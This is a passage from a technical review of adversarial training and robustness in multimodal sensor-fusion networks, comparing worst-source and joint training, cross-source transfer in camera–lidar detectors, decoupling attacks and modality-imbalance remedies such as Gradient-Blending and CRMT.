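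Summed single-source training does better than joint training in this model because the logistic loss is curved. An increase in the larger exposure raises the loss more than an equal decrease in the smaller one lowers it. For a scene with a clean margin of 5 and a budget of 1, the summed loss in the first example is 0.40 at the best split, 0.44 at the even split and 1.33 at $g_1 = 0$. The joint loss is 2.13 at all three. Summed training therefore has the same best split as worst-source training, as does alternating training, which minimises the same average.

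### Full budgets and a split budget

Training against a weaker kind of joint attack, in which the attacker must divide one budget between the two sources, is equivalent to worst-source training. If the attacker allocates a fraction $s$ to source one and $1-s$ to source two, the margin falls by $\epsilon\,(sE_1 + (1-s)E_2)$. This is a weighted average of the two single-source effects, so the attacker does the most harm by putting the whole budget into the more exposed source.

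Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a corresponding result for two kinds of bounded noise on one input, showing that an attacker who mixes scaled-down versions of both does no more harm to a linear classifier than one who picks the more harmful one. Ordinary joint training instead gives the attacker the full budget on every source, so its objective contains only the sum of the exposures.

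The method of Zhang and colleagues starts from a split budget. They approximate the rise in loss under a small attack as

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F\, \|x_m\|_F, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1,$$

where $w_m$ is the share of the budget spent on source $m$. Their vulnerability estimate, gradient size times feature size, plays the role of the exposure. A temperature setting determines how unevenly the attack divides the budget. As the temperature approaches zero, the whole budget goes to the most vulnerable source, and at high temperatures every source gets an equal share.

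Zhang and colleagues' training penalty, however, adds up the gradient sizes of all the sources. They argue that vulnerable sources contribute more to this sum and so receive more of the optimisation effort. But a plain sum has the same weakness as the joint objective, because gradient sizes of 1 and 6 give the same total as 3.5 and 3.5.

### Several kinds of attack on one input

A similar problem arises for image classifiers that must withstand several kinds of attack, such as slight changes to every pixel and large changes to a few pixels. Tramèr and Boneh compare a "max" strategy, which trains on the most harmful kind of attack for each image, with an "avg" strategy, which trains on all of them. For a fusion network, the "max" strategy would be worst-source training, with the source chosen separately for each example, and the "avg" strategy would be summed single-source training.

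They also prove that robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another. In their example, the input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it. An attack that shifts every feature a little can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An attack with a limit on the total change can reverse the strong feature but barely affects the sum of the weak ones. For suitable limits on the two attacks, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across them, no better than guessing.

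The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR10, networks trained against a single kind of attack had robust accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2% against that kind. If the two kinds of attack did not conflict, one network could in principle have resisted both on 66.2% of images. The max strategy reached 61.1% and the avg strategy 59.4%.

The ranking of the two strategies changed in later experiments. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks against three kinds of attack, which limit the largest change to a pixel, the Euclidean length of the change and the total change, respectively. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack by trying a move of each kind at each step and keeping the one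 that raises the loss most.

| Training | Handwritten digits, all attacks | CIFAR10, all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% |

The max strategy did worse than avg on CIFAR10 even though its objective matches the test. Maini and colleagues attribute this to poor local optima and to each attack searching only its own set of perturbations. Max was also hard to tune. On digits, only 10% of the settings they tried gave more than 40% robust accuracy, whereas about 40% of the settings for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%. *RAMP* (2024) reports a method that also beat max training and reached 53.3% on CIFAR10 against all its attack types. Training against the worst source therefore doesn't guarantee the best worst-source result in a deep network, despite its advantage in the linear model.

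Multi steepest descent would lose most of its benefit with separate sources. In one image, a perturbation can often satisfy several limits at once, so the attack can switch from one kind of perturbation to another and keep much of its progress. An attack restricted to one source would have to discard every change to the camera image before switching to lidar, so it would usually stay with the source it chose first. Attacking that source might raise the loss fastest at first but not the most after ten steps.

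The extra computation does carry over. Tramèr and Boneh expect it to be hard to find methods that need less computation than running one attack for each kind of perturbation when the sets of perturbations barely overlap.

### When two sources disagree

The proof about strong and weak features does not apply directly to fusion, because a camera attack cannot alter any lidar feature. But two sources can produce a similar conflict. Suppose an attacker can make either source look like a genuine example of the wrong class, and the lidar data shows a car but the camera image does not. There may be a car and an attack on the camera, or no car and an attack on the lidar. Either answer is wrong in one of these cases. If such attacks always succeed and the classes are equally common, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on average over the two attacks.

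A third source can resolve the conflict. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a rule for $N$ sensors that measure the same quantity when an attacker controls at most $q$ of them. The rule selects the group of $N - q$ sensors whose readings lie closest to their own average. It requires $N - 2q \geq 1$, so tolerating one attacked sensor takes at least three sensors. If two sensors read 20.0 and 20.2 metres and an attacked one reads 35.0, the rule selects the first two, whose average is 20.1, while the average of all three is 25.1.

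Fixed linear weights cannot ignore a source only when it disagrees with the others, because an attack on a source always shifts the weighted sum in proportion to that source's weight. The linear analysis therefore does not apply to networks that learn to ignore a disagreeing source. Comparing sources in this way requires readings of the same physical quantity, which raw camera images and lidar points do not provide.

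### What changes when the assumptions change

Equal budgets are an especially fragile assumption. If source two's budget in the first example is 10% smaller, the solutions to joint training are no longer tied. The joint objective is now lowest with all the shared weight on source two, because attacks there are slightly weaker. That source's exposure is then 5.4, although giving about 2.3 of the shared weight to source one and 1.7 to source two would keep both exposures at 3.3. Since budgets for different sensors come in different units, such small differences are partly arbitrary.

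The result also depends on how the budget measures a perturbation. Kim and Ghosh limit the change to each number. If the attacker may instead change each source by the same Euclidean length, the exposure of source $i$ is $\sqrt{\beta_i^2 + g_i^2}$, and joint training has a single solution, with $g_1 = 1.33$ and $g_2 = 2.67$. The exposures are then 1.67 and 3.33, while the best split for single-source attacks makes both 2.58. Joint training protects less well against these attacks than an even split, whose larger exposure is 2.83. Adding shared weight raises a source's exposure by less when its private weight is already large, so joint training gives more of the shared weight to the source that is already more exposed.

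Real sensors don't provide exact copies of a feature either. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) showed that adversarial training can be equivalent to the lasso, which is regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. According to *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012), the lasso has only one solution, with probability one, when the input values come from a continuous distribution. Exact copies violate that condition, but a little independent measurement noise in each sensor would restore it. This suggests that ties between splits would be rare in practice. However, the tie would probably break in favour of the more accurate sensor rather than equal exposures.

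Requiring clean predictions to stay fixed also rules out some useful tradeoffs between clean accuracy and robustness. In the unbalanced example, the model can get its worst exposure below 6 only by shrinking $\beta_2$. With all the shared weight on source one, reducing $\beta_2$ from 6 to 5 makes both exposures 5 but causes some errors on clean data.

Finally, the calculation compares optima, which training may not reach. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that adversarial training can fail to converge to the unique equilibrium classifier in a simple linear problem.

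### Later theory for nonlinear networks

Later theoretical work mostly asks how large an attack a given network is certain to withstand. *SAGG* (2026) considers networks with a separate encoder for each source and a linear classifier on top. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. Let $L_v$ be the largest factor by which the encoder for source $v$ and its classifier weights can magnify a change in the input. No perturbation of source $v$ alone can change the decision if its length is below

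$$\frac{\Delta}{2L_v}.$$

When the attacker can change every source, the guaranteed radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sum_u L_u^2}$. Like the joint objective, this radius can hide an imbalance between sources. For example, a network with factors $L_u$ of 5 and 5 has the same radius as one with factors of 1 and 7 if their score gaps $\Delta$ are equal. If only the weaker source is attacked, however, the guaranteed radius is $\Delta/10$ for the first network and $\Delta/14$ for the second.

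Two other analyses relate the guarantee to individual sources. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) derives a bound from each source's margin and its weight in the fused decision, then adjusts both during training. For late fusion of two sources, *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation. This bound grows as each source becomes more confident in the correct class.

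*MMCert* (2024) gets its guarantee from voting, without assuming linearity. It draws many random sub-samples of all the sources, runs the network on each one and outputs the most common prediction. The guarantee covers attacks on every source at once, so it also covers attacks on only one.

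## Does robustness to attacks on one source carry over to another?

Kim and Ghosh's linear model predicts that training a detector against camera attacks will make it more vulnerable to lidar attacks. Per-branch training on source one can reduce that source's exposure, without changing any clean prediction, by moving the shared weight to source two. In the first example above, moving all of it from an even split to source two lowers source one's exposure from 3 to 1 and raises source two's from 4 to 6, which makes source two easier to attack.

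Deep networks may behave differently because the layers after the fusion point process both sources, so making those layers less sensitive could protect against attacks on either one. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Measuring cross-source transfer

Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a network on clean data and another against attacks on source $i$, then attacks both copies through source $j$. Let $A_j^{(0)}$ and $A_j^{(i)}$ be their robust accuracies. The cross-source transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

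$$T_{i \to j} = A_j^{(i)} - A_j^{(0)}, \qquad i \neq j.$$

Transfer is positive if training against attacks on one source improves robustness to attacks on the other, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it reduces it. When $i = j$, the same subtraction gives the ordinary robustness gain on the source attacked during training.

Measuring transfer in both directions requires a table with one row for each trained network and one column for each test. The figures below are invented.

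| Training | Clean | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 80 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Camera attacks | 70 | 45 | 52 | 25 |
| Lidar attacks | 78 | 15 | 70 | 12 |
| Joint attacks | 68 | 40 | 62 | 35 |

Here the transfer from camera to lidar is 52 − 60 = −8, and from lidar to camera it is 15 − 20 = −5. The joint row does not measure transfer, because joint training covers both sources.

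The camera-trained network scores lower under lidar attack than the undefended network, mainly because it is less accurate even without an attack. Both lose about a quarter of their clean score to a lidar attack, with the undefended network losing 20 of its 80 points and the camera-trained network 18 of its 70. Lidar training barely changes clean accuracy, but the share of the score lost to a camera attack rises from 75% to 81%, so the network has become more sensitive to the camera.

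With three sources, the table needs at least four networks and sixteen scores, six of which measure transfer. Every score in a column must come from the same attack and budget. Many studies of fusion networks don't include all the networks the table needs. Yang and colleagues, for example, attack every source in each training update, so they can't test transfer to a source that wasn't attacked during training.

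### Camera and lidar on Waymo and KITTI

In *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) attacked camera and lidar networks that had no adversarial training. With Ayan Chakrabarti, they then extended the work to adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, the comparison of per-branch and joint training mentioned earlier.

The extended study covers 2D object detection, in which the network draws boxes on the camera image, using the KITTI and Waymo driving datasets. Its main detectors are two fusion versions of YOLOv4, a network that proposes and classifies boxes in a single pass. Both receive the lidar data as a depth map, an image whose pixel values are distances. The early fusion version adds this map to the colour image as an extra input, while the late fusion version processes the two separately and concatenates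 their features. The study also tests AVOD, the detector that Kim and Ghosh used.

Wang and colleagues trained each detector against one-step camera attacks, lidar attacks or both. One version of each attack could change the whole image or point cloud, and the other could change only the parts inside the boxes around cars. The Waymo test set had 202 frames, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

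On Waymo, camera training cut early fusion's clean score from 0.361 to 0.200, a loss of 45%. The network also became less robust to lidar attacks. Part of that drop in robustness may reflect the lower clean score, as in the invented table. Even if a lidar attack did no damage, the camera-trained network would score only 0.200, compared with 0.361 for the undefended one.

Lidar training usually reduced robustness to camera attacks too. The exception was late fusion trained on lidar attacks confined to the car boxes.

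Wang and colleagues reached mostly the same conclusions with the YOLO detectors on KITTI, so they do not think the problem is specific to one dataset. Early fusion was extremely robust to lidar attacks on KITTI, and they suspect it used the lidar even less there than on Waymo.

AVOD shows the clearest negative transfer. Training it against attacks on either source slightly improved its robustness to those attacks and reduced its robustness to attacks on the other source, as the linear model predicts. AVOD was also more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar than on the camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because AVOD converts the points to a bird's-eye-view map, which preserves the shift of each point. Converting the points to a depth map smooths out some of these shifts through projection and interpolation.

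In a second set of tests, Wang and colleagues used weaker, black-box attacks, which they computed on single-sensor detectors and then applied to the fusion detectors. Camera training clearly helped against these camera attacks, but lidar training brought no visible benefit against the lidar attacks. The lidar attacks had done little damage even without it, so there was little room for improvement.

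### What the joint training shows

Joint training gave small and uneven gains in robustness on Waymo. With AVOD, it made the network far more robust to camera attacks than per-branch training had, and about as robust to lidar attacks as lidar training had. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one sensor can be enough to protect that sensor, but that protecting the whole network requires joint training.

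Wang and colleagues present this as a partial disagreement with Kim and Ghosh, whom they describe as recommending joint training for single-source robustness. Kim and Ghosh actually proposed worst-source and alternating training, and joint training corresponds to their all-source baseline. Wang and colleagues tested neither proposal, so it is unknown whether either would avoid the harm that per-branch training caused.

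A weak joint attack may also have made joint training less effective. In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues attacked classifiers that decide whether there is a car directly ahead. The camera attack placed a computed sticker over half of the car's box, and the lidar attack could shift any point by up to five metres along each axis. Against early fusion with VGG, a standard image network, the camera attack succeeded in 63.6% of cases, but the joint attack succeeded in only 53.0%.

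An ideal joint attack would be at least as strong as an attack on the camera alone, since it could leave the lidar unchanged, so the algorithm must have missed the strongest perturbation. Joint training with such an attack would prepare the network for less harm than a camera attack alone can cause. The later study used different detectors and trained with one-step attacks, so it is uncertain whether the same thing happened there.

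### Overfitting or a shift of reliance?

Wang and colleagues argue that per-branch training does harm because the network overfits to an unrealistic attack. In their account, the network adapts to the perturbations it sees in training and loses features it needs for clean scenes and other attacks. Changing every pixel of an image is a plausible example of an unrealistic attack, since an attacker on the road could hardly do it. One-step training also risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist one-step attacks but still fails against multi-step attacks.

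The linear model suggests a different explanation, in which training against camera attacks makes the camera unreliable, so the network relies more on the lidar and lidar attacks do more damage. This could also explain the loss of clean accuracy, because the lidar data alone may not contain enough information to find every car.

The two explanations make different predictions about a network trained on camera attacks:

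| Test after camera training | If the network overfitted | If reliance shifted to lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the camera | Score stays the same or falls | Score rises |
| Switch off the lidar | Score falls about as much as the clean score did | Score falls much more than the clean score did |
| Use a new kind of camera attack | Little or no gain in robustness | Some gain, because the camera matters less |
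| Retrain with a realistic camera attack | Most of the harm disappears | Lidar attacks remain more damaging |

The earlier study ran some of these tests on detectors that had not been adversarially trained. The table shows their average precision for cars on KITTI. The detectors are fusion versions of the older YOLOv3, and the attack settings are the same as for the classifiers.

| Camera | Lidar | Early fusion | Late fusion |
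|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.607 | 0.603 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.005 | 0.068 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Clean | Off | 0.606 | 0.345 |
| Off | Clean | 0.000 | 0.055 |

Switching off the lidar lowered early fusion's score by only 0.001, so that detector hardly used it. If early fusion with YOLOv4 also hardly used the lidar, training against lidar attacks had almost no reliance on the lidar to remove. A shift of reliance then can't easily explain why this training would make camera attacks more damaging, but overfitting can. Training against camera attacks could shift much more reliance, because such a detector depends almost entirely on the camera.

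Late fusion used the lidar, since its score fell to 0.345 without it, but the lidar attack did not hurt its performance. A network can therefore rely on a source without being easy to attack through it.

Late fusion trained on car-box lidar attacks, the exception on Waymo, fits both explanations. An attack limited to the cars is more realistic, so overfitting to it should do less harm. It also leaves the rest of the point cloud intact, so the network is more likely to keep using the lidar. The background contains useful information, since changing only the background points was almost as effective as changing the whole cloud when Wang and colleagues attacked a lidar-only classifier.

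Tests that switch off a source by setting its input to zeros can be misleading, because the network is not used to seeing all zeros. With the camera off, the late-fusion detector predicted ten times as many boxes as usual. Replacing the image with one from a different scene would keep the input realistic while removing information about the current scene. Running this test before and after per-branch training would show directly whether the detector's reliance on the camera had changed.

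### Training for a missing source

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training a network to handle a missing source helps against attacks. They retrained their classifiers with feature dropout, which randomly replaces the camera or lidar features with zeros during training. This should make a network less likely to rely on one source alone. The table gives the results under camera-only attacks before and after retraining. ResNet is another standard image network.

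| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Success rate of the camera attack |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, VGG | 0.992 → 0.977 | 0.636 → 0.563 |
| Early fusion, ResNet | 0.977 → 0.939 | 0.385 → 0.222 |
| Late fusion, VGG | 0.977 → 0.977 | 0.446 → 0.615 |
| Late fusion, ResNet | 0.970 → 0.954 | 0.215 → 0.200 |

They conclude that dropout makes fusion networks more vulnerable to attacks, but in their results this happened with only one of the four classifiers. The camera attack succeeded less often against the other three, though the drop was clear only for early fusion with ResNet. Only about 66 test scenes had a car ahead, so even the largest increase in successful attacks amounts to eleven scenes. Lidar attacks rarely succeeded with or without dropout. The experiment gives no firm evidence that training for missing sources either helps or harms robustness to attacks.

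### A network that ignores a source can look robust

A network may have high accuracy under attacks on one source only because it does not use that source. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, found an example while comparing defences for networks that recognise events from video and sound. One defence, the prototype conformity loss, pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The table shows accuracy in per cent on recordings of musical instruments, under one-step attacks.

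| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, no defence | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Fusion, prototype conformity loss | 83.65 | 81.73 | 37.50 | 36.54 |
| Video only, no defence | 81.73 | 81.73 | 11.54 | 11.54 |

The defence raised accuracy under sound attacks by 30 points to 81.73%, the same accuracy as a network with no sound input. The defended network had come to depend almost entirely on video, and its accuracy under video attacks fell by about eight points.

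The same could happen after adversarial training. If training against video attacks made a network rely more on sound, for example, its robustness to those attacks would improve even if the video branch were as fragile as before. A train-by-test table should therefore also include networks that use only one source. If a fusion network matches the sound-only network on both clean and video-attacked data, it has probably stopped using the video.

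To discourage such one-sided defences, Tian and Xu propose a score called relative improvement. It adds a network's clean accuracy to its average accuracy under the three attacks, then subtracts the same total for the undefended fusion network. The score correctly penalises the video-only network on the music recordings, at −9.29. But on Kinetics-Sounds, a larger dataset of human activities, the same network scores +4.55 despite losing more than six points of clean accuracy. The prototype conformity loss gets a positive score on both datasets. Because a network that discards a source can still score well, the clean accuracy and the accuracy under each attack are also needed.

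### Evidence from other multimodal systems

Later work on systems with more kinds of input partly addresses the question. Zhang and colleagues attacked one source at a time after joint training on the CMU-MOSEI sentiment data. Adding their penalty on loss gradients improved robustness mainly for the most vulnerable sources and preserved it for the others. This shows that protecting one source need not weaken another when training covers them all. However, they did not measure whether robustness carries over to a source left out of the training, and they tested their video-only training only against attacks on all sources together.

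In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a camera and lidar detector against an adversarial object that appears in both sensors. With this training, the attack's success rate fell from 49.76% to 14.97%. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so it doesn't show that robustness to attacks on one sensor carries over to the other. The researchers also warn that such training may not protect against other kinds of perturbation.

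*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tested three systems that map different inputs to a common set of features, ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, on as many as six kinds of input, including images, sound and point clouds. Robustness differed widely between the kinds of input even though they shared features. All three systems did poorly on attacked images despite high clean accuracy, whereas ImageBind kept 15.40% accuracy on thermal images under the largest attack budget, 8/255. These systems had no adversarial training, so the comparison does not show whether training on attacked images would improve robustness to attacks on sound.

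What a model learns about content can transfer well to a kind of input it wasn't trained on. *OmniGuard* (2025) trains a safety classifier on three kinds of input at a time, out of text, images, video and sound, and tests it on the fourth. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.4 on the untrained kind, compared with 81.8 on kinds included in training. This result is weak evidence about adversarial robustness, because a threat means much the same in speech as in writing, but a perturbation of pixels has no obvious counterpart in a sound recording. A train-by-test table for attacks could still use the same leave-one-out design.

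### Attacks that decouple image and text

Some attacks target the link between two sources. *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MUROAN, which does this by removing small parts of an image or text. For instance, hiding a few pixels of the relevant object may change the answer to a question about a picture.

MUROAN first removes each part of the input in turn and records which removals change the fused features. It then removes combinations of these parts, starting with the smallest combinations, until the network gives a wrong answer. The removed parts may come from the image, the text or both. The attack is limited by the number of parts removed, not by the size of the change to each.

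Vishwamitra and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, the search finds the smallest successful removal. However, the proof does not account for redundancy. If two parts supply the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, so neither enters the search, even though removing both would fool the network. Fusion networks often receive such duplicate information.

The experiments covered three networks, one that answers questions about pictures and two that detect hateful memes. Each attack ran for at most 500 iterations. The baseline was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes only the image.

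| Network and task | MUROAN: success rate | MUROAN: input changed | Carlini–Wagner: success rate | Carlini–Wagner: input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, picture questions | 100% | 1.16% | 79.77% | 93.99% |
| Late fusion, memes | 97.25% | 16.93% | 59.11% | 99.86% |
| MMBT, memes | 83.33% | 5.73% | 47.19% | 94.92% |

The share of input an attack changes is not a fair measure of its strength, because MUROAN deletes a few parts completely while the Carlini–Wagner attack changes almost every pixel slightly. The success rates also don't show that image attacks are generally weak, since an image-only PGD attack fooled Pythia almost every time in a preliminary test on 100 questions about pictures.

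Vishwamitra and colleagues generated 247 adversarial examples for MMBT, a network that processes image features and words together. They added these to the original meme dataset and retrained the network from scratch. The retrained network classified nearly 100% of the added examples correctly, but new attacks still fooled it. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training is not enough to protect against decoupling attacks.

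The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. A network can memorise a fixed set of 247 examples, whereas adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it recomputes the attack as the weights change. The paper also gives no success rate for the new attacks, so the retraining may have helped somewhat. A proper test would run MUROAN against the current network at every update, which would take a lot of computation because the attack has to search through combinations of removals for every training example.

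## How does reliance on one source limit the training?

A fusion network can only recover from an attack on one source if another branch can supply the answer. Often no other branch can, because one source was easier to learn from and the other branches learned much less than they could have. Researchers call this modality imbalance. It usually arises in ordinary training on clean data, and adversarial training doesn't necessarily remove it.

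### Adding a source can lower accuracy

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) studied the problem in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, using Kinetics, a dataset of video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. They trained networks on video frames, sound and optical flow (a map of how the image moves between frames), separately and together. The fusion networks concatenated the branches' features just before the classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

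| Sources | Fusion network | Best network using one of these sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and frames | 71.4 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Frames and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (frames) |

In principle, a fusion network can always match the best single-source network by giving the other sources zero weight, but training did not find that solution. The fusion network for sound and frames had a lower training error than the frames-only network but a higher validation error, which means it had overfitted. Sound overfitted most and frames least, so no single training schedule suited both.

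Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each branch its own classifier in addition to the shared one and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. For each classifier, it measures the fall in validation loss, $G$, and the growth in the gap between training and validation loss, $O$. Each classifier's loss is weighted in proportion to $G/O^2$. If two branches make equal progress but one overfits twice as much, that branch gets a quarter of the other's weight. In a comparison on sound and frames, accuracy was 71.7% with ordinary joint training, 74.7% with fixed weights, and 75.8% with weights recomputed during training.

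### A shared error signal

Other researchers emphasise that the slower branch learns too little. When a network concatenates features and applies a linear classifier, the score for class $c$ is a sum of one contribution per source:

$$f_c = W_c^{(1)}\phi^{(1)} + W_c^{(2)}\phi^{(2)} + b_c,$$

where $\phi^{(m)}$ stands for the features of source $m$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to $f_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the correct class. Both branches learn from this same error.

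Suppose there are two classes and the sound branch alone gives the correct class a logit lead of 4. The predicted probability of the correct class is then 98.2%, so the error is 0.018. The error was 0.5 before training, so the error signal reaching the video branch is now about 28 times weaker, even if that branch has learned nothing. The sound branch's error signal has shrunk just as much, but that branch has already learned its features.

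The survey *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) illustrates this effect on CREMA-D, a dataset of sound and video. Compared with networks trained on each source alone, the video branch of a jointly trained network lost more accuracy than the sound branch. According to *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), networks tend to learn sound faster than images in video recognition.

### Modality competition

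*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that one source can crowd out another even when both are informative. In the paper's model, each class has a characteristic pattern in each source. In a small fraction $\mu_r$ of examples, the pattern in source $r$ is too weak to identify the class. Each source has a one-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs.

Let $\Gamma_r$ measure how well the best-matching neuron in branch $r$ has picked up the pattern for a given class. Early in training, each step changes it by approximately

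$$\Gamma_r \leftarrow \Gamma_r + \eta A_r\, \Gamma_r^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \geq 3,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_r$ is a factor of moderate size and $q$ describes the curve of the neuron's activation function near zero. The larger $\Gamma_r$ is, the faster it grows, so a small lead becomes a large one. For example, let $q = 3$ and let the factors be equal, with starting values of 0.011 and 0.010. With small steps, when the first value reaches 1, the second is still only about 0.1. The first source then brings down the loss, and the second stays near its starting level for most of the remaining training.

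Which source the network relies on depends on the strength of the pattern in each source and on the random initial weights. The network is more likely to rely on the source with stronger patterns, but it always has some chance of relying on the other. The outcome is determined separately for each class, so a network could learn some classes mainly from one source and the rest mainly from the other.

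If the network learns to rely on source $r$ with probability $p_r$, it makes no errors on its training data but has a test error of about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $\mu_r$ is the approximate test error of a network trained on source $r$ alone. With $p_1 = 0.7$, $p_2 = 0.3$, $\mu_1 = 4\%$ and $\mu_2 = 10\%$, the error is about 5.8%, compared with about 4% for a network trained on source one alone.

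Huang and colleagues also prove that, with some probability, a branch taken from the joint network has a test error of at least $1/K$ on its own, where $K$ is the number of classes. This bound is about the error from misclassifying every example of one class. It is much lower than the $1 - 1/K$ error of random guessing, although they describe the result as almost random guessing.

Failures of this kind occurred in an item classifier that used images and text. When the jointly trained image encoder was frozen and tested alone, its accuracy on classes such as "fabric" and "business" fell to zero, although an image-only network had recognised some items in these classes.

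### Balancing the branches

Many balancing methods slow down the source that learns faster. *PMR* (2022) describes two earlier examples. On-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM) lowers the learning rate of the stronger source, and another method randomly drops the sound branch. *PMR* objects that slowing one source does not directly help the other improve, and proposes speeding up the slower source instead. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) slows down sources that have already acquired enough information, particularly early in training. *Multimodal Negative Learning* uses the dominant source to guide the weaker one.

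These methods mainly aim to improve accuracy on clean data. They are relevant to attacks because a stronger second branch might compensate when the favoured source is wrong.

### Why an attack on the favoured source is decisive

Suppose two networks recognise actions from sound and video. Each network's score is a weighted sum of two margins, one per source. A source's margin is positive when that source favours the correct class, and the network answers correctly when its score is positive. Suppose also that a perturbation of length 1 changes the attacked source's margin by at most 1.

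| Network | Sound: weight × margin | Video: weight × margin | Score | Attack on sound needed to reach zero | Attack on video needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2 × 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.125 | 8.5 |
| Balanced | 1 × 2 | 1 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two networks have almost the same clean scores, but an attacker can defeat the imbalanced one through sound with a perturbation only about half as long. Video contributes just 0.25 in the imbalanced network, so it can't outweigh even weak false evidence from sound. To defeat the balanced network, the attacker must turn sound into strong evidence for the wrong class. The linear model of shared features led to a similar result, but its total weight on the shared feature stayed fixed, whereas in the imbalanced network the video branch has also failed to learn.

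Zequn Yang, Wei and colleagues give a general form of this calculation in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*. For a network that concatenates features and applies a linear classifier, no attack on source one can change the decision between the correct class and its closest rival if its Euclidean length is below

$$\frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

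The margin $\zeta_m$ is the distance from source $m$'s features to the boundary between the two classes. The integration factor $c_m$ determines how strongly a change in that margin affects the fused decision. The constant $\tau_m$ limits how much the margin can change per unit of perturbation, and $\beta$ is the difference between the two classes' bias terms.

An attack on source two has the same numerator but $c_2\tau_2$ as its denominator. Imbalance between the sources therefore lowers the bound in two ways. The neglected source has a small margin, which reduces the numerator for attacks on either source. The favoured source has a large integration factor, which increases the denominator for attacks on that source. Training favours a source because it separates the classes well, regardless of how easy it is to attack. If the favoured source also has a large $\tau$, the bound is lower still.

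### Enlarging the weaker margin

Zequn Yang and colleagues turn the bound into a method called Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT). In an ordinary classifier, the margins and the integration factors depend on the same weights, so changing one also changes the other. CRMT avoids this by giving each source class vectors that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Separate weights $a_k^{(m)}$ then set how much source $m$ counts towards class $k$.

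Training has two steps. In the first, the network minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_m \frac{\sum_{k \neq y} \exp s_k^{(m)}}{\exp s_y^{(m)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $s_k^{(m)}$ is the score that source $m$ alone gives to class $k$. The fraction is large when a source fails to separate the correct class from the others. If it is 0.1 for sound and 2 for video, video accounts for 2/2.1, or 95%, of the pressure to improve. The video branch thus keeps learning after sound has made the fused prediction correct.

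In the second step, the trainer freezes the encoders and class vectors and adjusts only the weights $a_k^{(m)}$ to raise the bound. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, each step improved robustness on its own, but the right-angled vectors alone did not. The second step alone helped only marginally, plausibly because changing the weights can't help much if one branch has learned little.

CRMT needs no attacked inputs, but it can be combined with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Kinetics-Sounds under PGD attacks on one source, with perturbations of length up to 1. MMAT is an existing form of multimodal adversarial training.

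| Training | Clean | Video attacked | Sound attacked | Video missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Gradient-Blending | 70.4 | 65.6 | 15.7 | 48.3 | 43.0 |
| MMAT | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

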